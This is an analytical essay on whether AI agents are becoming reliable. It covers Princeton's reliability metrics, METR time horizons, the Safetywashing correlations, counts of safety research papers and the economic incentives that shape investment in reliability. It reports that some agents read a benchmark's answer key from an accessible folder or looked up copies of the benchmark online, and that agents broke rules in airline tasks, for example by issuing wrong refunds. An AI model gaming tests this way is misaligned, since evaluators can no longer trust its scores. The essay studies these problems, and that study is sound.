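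Pan and his co-authors, who are reliability engineers, argue that average accuracy measures only capability. They say a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, which is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its data change. Their definition of failure also differs from that of most benchmarks. They count an agent as working properly if it notices that it lacks information and hands the case to a person, and as failing if it reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would score the first case as a failure and the second as a success.

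### Twelve measurements

The most thorough attempt to measure the reliability of AI agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton. It identifies four recurring concerns in how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries treat reliability, and turns them into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

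| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative spread in cost, time and similar quantities |
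| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools return errors, divided by ordinary accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data fields change name, order or format |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
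| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result (0 or 1) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that did occur |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which cases to check.

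Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, which they measure with the Brier score. They leave safety out because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent average. They use "safety" to mean only operational safety, and they did not test deliberate attacks.

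The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service tasks such as changing bookings and paying refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for nearly every agent, because an agent that is confident of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

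Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, gave its tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data it received. Afterwards they asked it how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation or refunding the wrong amount.

Where a model allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that the model always chose its most probable next word, but the runs still differed. They attribute this partly to the order in which a busy server adds up numbers, the kind of effect Rahimi and Recht complained about in 2017.

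### Corrections to the study

The study's preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, as the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains. The formula divided an estimate of the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate. But the estimate included a small-sample correction that made it too large by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. Whenever the runs disagreed, the ratio therefore exceeded 1 and the score was negative, which the software changed to zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored zero, as did one that succeeded in three. The corrected formula gives them scores of 0.36 and 0.04. Four outside readers noticed the error independently.

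The team also found that the GAIA answer key was in a folder the agents could open, and that some agents went straight to copies of the benchmark on the web. The team blocked both routes and tested newer models. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced the 14-model draft, described the reliability gains as modest. The conclusion is much the same for 15 models with the corrected formula.

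With only five runs, the corrected formula still slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. Agent B has a true consistency of 0.04, but by luck it would solve some tasks five times out of five and others only once, so its measured score would average about 0.23.

### How much did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably, but consistency hardly did.

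The table compares older and newer models from the same companies. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
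| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

In all three pairs the newer model is better on every measure, but consistency improves less than predictability. "A small improvement" is hard to interpret, because the reliability scale has no natural unit. Even the weakest model in the study has an overall reliability of 0.69, since it copes with tool errors as well as the others and fails most tasks consistently. The best has 0.87. Across the 15 models on the dashboard, the more accurate ones are, with few exceptions, more reliable. The correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, and ten extra percentage points of accuracy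 go with about 0.026 of extra reliability. Whether the gain is small depends on how much a gain of 0.1 matters to someone who uses the agent, which the index doesn't measure.

Part of the correlation is also built into the metrics. The Brier score isn't quite independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that can't tell which tasks it will fail might always report its average accuracy, a, as its confidence. Its Brier score would be 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.76 for an accuracy of 60% and 0.84 for 80%. The agent would be rated more "predictable" as it became more accurate, even though its confidence would never indicate which tasks it would fail.

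This agent provides a baseline for judging real ones. With GPT-5.2's accuracy on τ-bench, it would score 0.761, well above GPT-5.2's actual score of 0.695. With GPT-5.5's accuracy, it would score 0.837, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.844. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.64, far below its baseline of 0.75, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80, still slightly below its baseline of 0.835. The newer models have therefore largely stopped being overconfident, but their confidence scores are not much better than the baseline's at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and was worse in some of the latest models.

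Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, because an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little room to vary. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* allows an unusually fair comparison. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, solved 20.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79.5%. These rates are equally far from 50%, so both agents had the same room to vary. Haiku's outcome consistency was 0.76 and GPT-5.5's was 0.83. In two years, the success rate nearly quadrupled, while variation between runs fell by a little over a quarter. With only 26 tasks, even that reduction could be partly luck.

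The result for rule-breaking is much more encouraging. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. But GPT-5.5's violations were nearly as serious, with an average severity of 0.60 compared with 0.70 for Haiku, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The most common violation among all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Most models handled broken tools well but did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The same model's consistency can also vary by task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. According to Princeton's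 *Benchmark* page for GAIA, only one of the 15 models was less consistent than GPT-5.5 on that benchmark.

These figures come from two benchmarks, and each model ran in only one harness. The GPT-6 Astra example in the previous section shows how much a different harness can change a score. The study also doesn't include Astra or the other models released since May 2026. The safety figures depend on a language model's judgment, which may be unreliable. The temperature was set to zero, which may have made some agents look steadier than they would with the settings people normally use.

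These measurements also don't capture reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues agree. They say that nobody can yet list the conditions an agent will meet or define failure for every open-ended task, and they point out that software engineers counted defects for years before they had formal models of reliability. Pan and colleagues are stricter and accept a reliability claim only for a specified system in specified conditions. The Princeton metrics are good enough for comparing models, but the shop couldn't use them to estimate how many wrong refunds to expect per month.

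### Does enough capability bring reliability?

The obvious objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and it is also well calibrated if it always reports full confidence. If greater capability does bring reliability, researchers can make agents reliable by continuing to raise benchmark scores, and the complaint that the field neglects reliability is much weaker.

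Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect and has little practical use. Present models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and whenever they get close, researchers design harder benchmarks. Until accuracy is perfect, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. They add that a model with a high score on a benchmark's original wording may still fail when the wording changes.

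The arithmetic mostly supports them. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)² and a pass^5 of at least a⁵. An agent like B, whose chance of success is the same on every task, has exactly these minimum values.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
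| 99% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

An accuracy of 90% guarantees very little reliability in this sense. Accuracy has to reach about 99% before it guarantees that an agent is reliable. But the reply's point about harder benchmarks is less convincing, because researchers move on to harder tasks while the shop will have the same kind of refunds to process next year. If accuracy on refunds goes from 80% to 99%, the shop gets a reliable agent even if nobody ever worked on reliability, though how long that takes matters to the shop.

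Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may find a better one. They accept this and suggest that users ignore the metrics that don't suit their purpose. They also think agents need much less reliability when a person checks their output, as with coding assistants, than when they act alone.

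### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

Figures from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, allow a rough test of both positions. METR measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

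If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Its time horizon for a success rate q is then −ln(q)/λ. Because λ cancels out in the ratio of two horizons, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon for any such agent, however capable. The 99% horizon should be 0.014 times the 50% horizon.

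METR originally measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) later raised the 50% figure to 320 minutes with a larger set of tasks, and in March METR corrected a modelling choice, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. These changes are small compared with the gap between 93 and 27 minutes.

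Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than its success at long ones would suggest, most likely because length is only part of what makes a task hard. Some tasks of every length may require something the model can't do, which would lower its success rate even on short ones. A user who can recognise those tasks in advance could rely on the model more for the rest. But METR's curve can't show whether the failures are predictable in this way, because a model that always solves the same 80% of tasks would have the same 80% horizon as one that has an 80% chance of solving each task.

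The 80% horizon is growing quickly, which is the best evidence for the view that capability brings reliability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. Recent estimates for the 50% horizon are about the same. If both keep growing at that pace, the 80% horizon will follow the 50% horizon after a constant delay. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. At that pace, the best models would go from completing a job half the time to completing it four times in five in about 14 months.

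The delay is much longer for a user who needs 99% reliability. It would be about two years if the failure rate were constant. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5, extrapolated far beyond what the tasks can support, gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds and a delay of about four years. That last figure is unreliable, since a few badly specified tasks could produce it. Still, the delay suggests how both sides can be right. Agents probably do become more reliable at a fixed task as they become more capable, but people start giving them longer tasks as soon as they can sometimes do them, so the agents in use at any time are often working on tasks they still fail a lot.

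It is also uncertain whether the trend will continue. By May 2026 the strongest models had reached horizons of 16 hours, and METR has said since then that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer ones. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's models have made no clear progress on real tasks from the company's own research. If he is right, the gains on METR's self-contained tasks are not carrying over to messier work. But this is one interpretation of one company's tests, and it concerns average success, so it does not show whether the models became more consistent.

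Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* provides a newer measurement of consistency, reporting pass^5 for 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%, the best model with openly available weights scored 33%, and three models scored close to zero. Toloka sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in the result.

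That comparison is misleading, because a coin comes up heads five times in a row only 3% of the time. Even under the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 solved only about 60% of the tasks, so its average success rate can't have been much higher. An agent like B with that average would have a pass^5 of 8%. GPT-5.5 was much more like agent A. It solved the same half or so of the tasks every time, and most of its failures were on tasks it rarely or never solved. On this evidence, its main problem with office work in 2026 was capability, and better models may well fix it. Its results on GAIA were far more erratic, so the answer seems to depend on the kind of work.

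### Safetywashing

Greater capability may bring some kinds of reliability and safety but not others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the scores of dozens of language models on each safety benchmark followed their general capability. It reduced each model's scores on standard capability benchmarks to one number, using the statistical component that accounts for most of the differences between models.

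In "Safetywashing", Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. On some benchmarks, including one that tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models did worse. The Brier score also followed capability closely, while a measure of calibration alone did not. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers report these correlations and concentrate on properties that do not improve with capability.

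Later work adds to the reasons for suspicion, including the finding by Desai and colleagues that scores on the bias benchmark BBQ go with reasoning ability. Ren and colleagues' kind of check, run on the figures that Princeton publishes for its 15 models, with average accuracy as the measure of capability, gives these correlations:

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.91 |
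| Compliance with rules | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.12 |

With only 15 models, the figures around 0.5 could be due to chance, but the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. Calibration now improves with capability, although the purer measure of calibration did not in 2024. This may be because developers have started to train for it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers are training for both calibration and safety, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret.

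That possibility makes high correlations hard to interpret, both in this table and in *Safetywashing*. Newer models are more capable, and their developers have usually also done more work on their behaviour, so capability and behaviour improve together even if one does not affect the other. The low correlations are easier to interpret. Accuracy rose from 17% to 80% across these models, but that was not enough to make them behave consistently when customers worded the same request differently.

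## How much of the field's work goes to reliability and safety?

If greater capability doesn't make agents respond consistently when customers reword their requests, someone has to work on that problem directly. Nobody keeps a register of who does, but several groups have counted research papers. Their estimates of the share that concerns safety range from about 2% to 16%, mostly because they counted different things.

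### How to count safety papers

Estimating the share of papers that are about safety requires a definition of safety research, a set of papers to search, a way to decide which of them fit the definition, and a total to divide by. A person, a list of keywords or a trained program can classify the papers.

Safety papers are rare, so a classifier's mistakes can greatly distort their measured share. If a fraction p of papers are about safety, and the classifier catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the measured share is sp + f(1 − p). With quite a good classifier (s = 90% and f = 1%) and a true share of p = 2%, the measured share is 2.8%, and more than a third of the flagged papers are not about safety.

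The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, made the broadest count. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a model to find them among hundreds of millions of academic articles. Its deliberately wide definition of safety includes security and related concerns. ETO counted only articles with English titles and abstracts, and it warns that the model produces some false positives. The yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew.

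ETO's newer tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over those years and Chinese output by 365%. The tables don't give safety's share of all AI research, so they don't show whether it has changed from 2%.

A much narrower count gives a higher figure for recent years. In 2026 a team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. The model sorted them into four classes. One was AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced models and from models with unintended goals. The others were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. These are the results for the safety class:

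| Year | Safety share | Number on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The missing conference probably makes little difference, since the three conferences have had similar shares. A bigger limitation is that the model's input was only titles and abstracts, which show how researchers present their work. More researchers will mention safety as it becomes fashionable. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

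The 2% and 8.3% figures differ mainly because they cover different years. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up 0.9% of papers at the three conferences. That is less than half of ETO's figure for almost the same years, as expected given the conference count's narrower definition of safety. The denominators also differ. ETO's 2% implies a total of more than two million AI articles, presumably including many that apply existing methods to crops or X-rays, while the three conferences mostly publish work on the methods themselves.

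### Did safety research really grow 25-fold?

The conference figures show the safety share rising 25-fold in seven years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, shows no similar rise in the share of papers on responsible AI, a category that covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. It searched for keywords in papers at those three conferences and three others. The number of responsible AI papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share at each of the four general conferences was about 8% in 2025. Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019, apart from a fall at one of the four, AAAI, from about 13% in 2024.

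The closest comparison is between the counts of papers on security and safety alone. For 2019, the keyword search found 162 such papers and the language model found 9. For 2025, they found 641 and 744. The 2025 counts are close, but three extra conferences can't plausibly explain the 18-fold gap in 2019.

More likely, the language model was used to identify a kind of safety research that barely existed in 2019. People then worried much less about whether a chatbot would deceive its developers than about whether an image classifier could be fooled. The keyword search has roughly the opposite weakness, because it can miss new work that uses new terms. By the keyword count, security and safety papers increased fourfold in six years, while total papers at the three main conferences increased four-and-a-half-fold. The share of researchers working on safety in a broad sense may therefore have risen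 much less than 25-fold, and a large part of the measured increase may come from a change in which dangers they study.

That change is still substantial, and most of it came from people outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, although the search missed some links.

The papers labelled as safety are also spread very unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were on alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as its developers intend. Only 53 were on monitoring and nine on control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm. Alignment training is particularly hard to classify as safety work, because a model that follows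 instructions better is also a better product.

Researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers to study the tension between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They think problems that matter to both groups offer one of the best ways forward. A paper on such a problem could reasonably count as either safety or ethics.

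### The missing count of reliability

None of this shows whether the field neglects reliability, the other half of the complaint. The conference classification groups reliability with truthfulness and explainability in a separate class, and its summary of results gives no total for that class. Even a total would mix papers on consistent behaviour with papers on explaining a model's decisions. Stanford HAI's framework for responsible AI includes "validity and reliability", with the example of a team that sets failure thresholds before launch and then checks them in use, but none of the four topics for which it counts papers corresponds to this. The closest is transparency and explainability, with 405 papers in 2025.

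In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted reliability research together with safety research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they placed 1,178 of these in the combined category. They split credit for each paper by its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

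| Source | Papers searched | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research of all kinds, 2018–2023 | Safety, security and related concerns | 2% |
| 2026 classification | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | Advanced models and unintended goals | 8.3% |
| Stanford HAI | Four general conferences, 2025 | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | About 8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 12% (universities), 16% (companies) |

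The combined category still doesn't show how much of the work concerns reliability. In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers that mention hallucinations (statements a model makes up), coding errors or factual errors. They found the equivalent of 28 university papers (0.8% of the universities' output) and 24 company papers (1.6% of the companies'). The search would miss other reliability research, such as a paper on calibration or on whether an agent behaves the same way twice. But made-up facts are probably the best-known failure of language models, and they would still be a small topic if the true count were three times as high.

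Strauss and colleagues also found little research on what happens after release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with the high-risk uses and problems they searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They used two language models to sort the papers on testing, and the models classified only around 15 to 35% as dealing substantively with systems in use. Four papers in the whole collection examined moderation and filtering, which most commercial chatbots depend on. Companies hold nearly all the data on how their systems behave with customers, so outside researchers can't easily fill this gap. Strauss and colleagues suggest several causes, including commercial pressure and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks, but a count of papers can't show how much each contributes.

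Engineers from the older safety disciplines had looked for the same neglect some years earlier. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems, such as cars and industrial robots, faster than anyone was checking the results. They searched 16 journals and conferences on safety, software and machine learning for papers from 2015 to 2020, and found 140. To their surprise, 36 examined whether systems containing machine learning were safe, almost as many as the 38 that used machine learning to design such systems. Another 74 used it to analyse safety, for example by mining accident reports.

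Askarpour and colleagues later realized that searching for titles with words such as "safety" and "risk" could miss relevant papers, because someone who designs a vision system for a car may take the importance of safety for granted and never mention it. So they searched two conferences on vehicles and transport for papers on machine learning, without requiring a safety word, and found the expected gap. In six years, one conference had no papers on the safety of machine learning components and the other had only a couple, among dozens on using machine learning in vehicles. This is better evidence of neglect than a low percentage across all of AI, because everyone at those conferences was working on machines that can kill people. But it covers only two conferences before 2021, and they saw the overall gap narrowing by 2020.

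In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri, Card and colleagues (2022) examined how researchers justified their work in 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. The most common grounds were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected their project with a need in society, and 1% discussed how it might do harm. This fits Koch and Peterson's findings about the pressure for record scores. However, a paper can improve reliability without discussing society, so the 1% measures how researchers argued for their work more than what the work was good for.

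### Inside the companies

A handful of companies build the most capable systems, so their own work on reliability and safety matters more than their share of conference papers suggests, but it is also much harder to see. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to estimate from titles whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index concerned safety. The estimated safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

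Those trends are weak evidence about effort. Anthropic published about 17 of the posts a year, so a few announcements about coding products could change its share substantially. Blog posts and technical papers also take very different amounts of work, a limitation noted in the analysis.

A more general problem is that companies don't publish all their research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney et al., 2024) counted safety papers from leading developers and warned that unpublished work could be a significant omission. A result may go unpublished because competitors could use it, or because nobody wants to write the paper. If companies guard their capability research more closely than their safety research, which seems likely, the published record will overstate the safety share. For example, if 5% of a company's research is on safety, and it publishes half of that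 work but only a tenth of the rest, safety will make up 21% of its papers. The 16% that Strauss and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a much smaller share of the actual work.

Staff numbers suggest that safety gets a small share of the work at large AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at the highest of five such companies and less than 1% at the lowest. These are rough upper limits based on public information, and they apparently count all employees, including sales and administration. Safety teams would be a larger share of research staff. The figures also predate any transfers of staff to safety and security after the incidents of 2026.

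It is also unclear whom to count. Arb Research describes safety at Meta as "integrated into" capabilities research, although the company also has a separate alignment group, so counting only dedicated teams would miss part of the work. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people across the industry work, in some sense, on what it calls iterative alignment, which means correcting a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs during and after training. Most of them belong to teams that turn newly trained models into products. They probably do more than anyone else to make a refund agent follow its instructions, but a count of safety teams may leave them out.

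Companies say even less about computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. Citing people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* in May 2024 that the team had never received it.

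In a 2025 survey of businesses that use AI, run by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 22% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $50 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, that minimum is about 0.17% of revenue. But the share of organisations that said they were actively working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% in 2024 to 71% in 2025, higher than for any other risk. A bank that checks its chatbot's answers seldom publishes a paper about it, so some of the reliability work missing from the research literature may be happening within businesses that use AI. The survey relies on managers' accounts of their own organisations and does not show how well the checks work.

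### What share would be enough?

The best-known proposal is that large technology companies and public funders should give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) made it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a Science article whose 25 signatories included Russell. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities, and contrasted it with an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Their main reason was that capabilities were advancing quickly while several safety problems needed research breakthroughs that might take years. They argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Their list of problems included robustness in unfamiliar situations, so the money would also fund some work on reliability.

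This is a good argument for spending more than developers did in 2024, but it doesn't show that the share should be one third. The right share is the point where moving another researcher or another million dollars to safety would no longer reduce expected harm enough to justify the progress lost elsewhere. Nobody has measured where that point is. Even when the possible harm is very large, extra spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, and the number of good ideas will grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

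The one-third target is for spending, so the 8.3% share of conference papers also doesn't mean that the field is a quarter of the way there. At the largest developers, much of the research money goes to computing power. If a company spends $9 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, a third of its research budget is $3.3 billion. It could move all its researchers to safety and still miss the target unless they also used a great deal of computing power.

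Critics of such targets object that a share of papers measures neither quality nor need. The conference count supports their objection. It includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and 286 on red-teaming, which looks for weaknesses by attacking the model. Yet Stanford HAI reports that when testers attacked models on a safety benchmark called AILuminate, every model performed worse, including several that had earned good ratings under ordinary use. A single paper that solved the problem would be more useful than all of these but would add only one to the count. The number of papers on the subject might well fall afterward, and the field would then look more negligent by this measure even though the problem had been solved.

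An auditor could at least check a budget target, provided the auditor and the company agree on what counts. Without a strict definition, a developer could get much closer to the one-third target by counting the people who already train its models to follow instructions toward it, and the shop's refund agent would make the same mistakes as before.

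## Why might a competitive field under-invest in reliability?

A developer that relabels its staff to meet a budget target is reacting as people often do when someone rewards one measurable part of their work. Economists can explain this reaction and several other reasons competing sellers invest less in reliability than everyone affected would choose. They can also explain why sellers often avoid this. It is less certain how far these explanations apply to AI, because most of the evidence comes from economic models and other industries.

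### Two tasks and one reward

In 1991, American schools were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, so that extra pay for one draws attention away from the others. They proved that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the work well. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it for attention.

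Suppose an AI laboratory divides ten units of effort between capability, c, and reliability, r. Its payoff is 3√c + 1√r, because buyers see mainly benchmark scores. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The laboratory does best when one more unit would add the same amount in either place:

3/(2√c) = 1/(2√r), so c = 9r.

It puts nine units into capability, which has a weight of 3, and one into reliability. If reliability also had a weight of 3, the split would be five units each. Even a partial improvement in what buyers can see would make a large difference, since giving reliability a weight of 2 would raise the effort on it from one unit to about three.

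The example also shows that a very lopsided division of effort can do fairly little damage. If customers really value both qualities equally, the nine-to-one split is worth 12 to them and the even split 13.4, so they lose about 11% of the value even though the laboratory puts only a fifth of the right effort into reliability. The loss is small because the first unit of effort adds the most value. It would be much larger if reliability needed a lot of work before it improved at all, or if a rare failure could be ruinous.

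An employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can keep workers from neglecting a task that is hard to measure by weakening the reward for the one that is easy to measure. Nobody can do that for AI research as a whole, because buyers, investors and reviewers each respond to benchmark scores independently. A single company has more options, such as dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For a laboratory, that would mean a separate reliability team whose pay doesn't depend on scores. Russell would presumably object that such a team would be trying to add reliability to a system others had already designed.

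The evidence from AI fits this theory but is only weak support for it. In Princeton's measurements, calibration and rule-following improved much more than consistency. This may be because developers are training for the first two while few benchmarks report consistency, but consistency may also be harder to improve. The evidence would be stronger if developers shifted their effort toward consistency after a benchmark for it became popular.

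### Buyers who cannot tell

The laboratory gained little from reliability because buyers couldn't see it. George Akerlof showed in a 1970 article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, that buyers' inability to see quality can drive good products out of a market.

Suppose a reliable refund agent costs $80,000 to build and is worth $100,000 to a shop, while an unreliable one costs $20,000 and is worth $40,000. Half the vendors sell each kind, and all of them claim to be reliable. A shop that can't tell the difference will pay at most the average value, $70,000. That doesn't cover the cost of building a reliable agent, so the vendors who make them give up or switch to the cheap kind. Shops soon realise this and pay no more than $40,000. If shops could tell which agents were reliable, the sale of a reliable one at $90,000 would benefit both the shop and the vendor.

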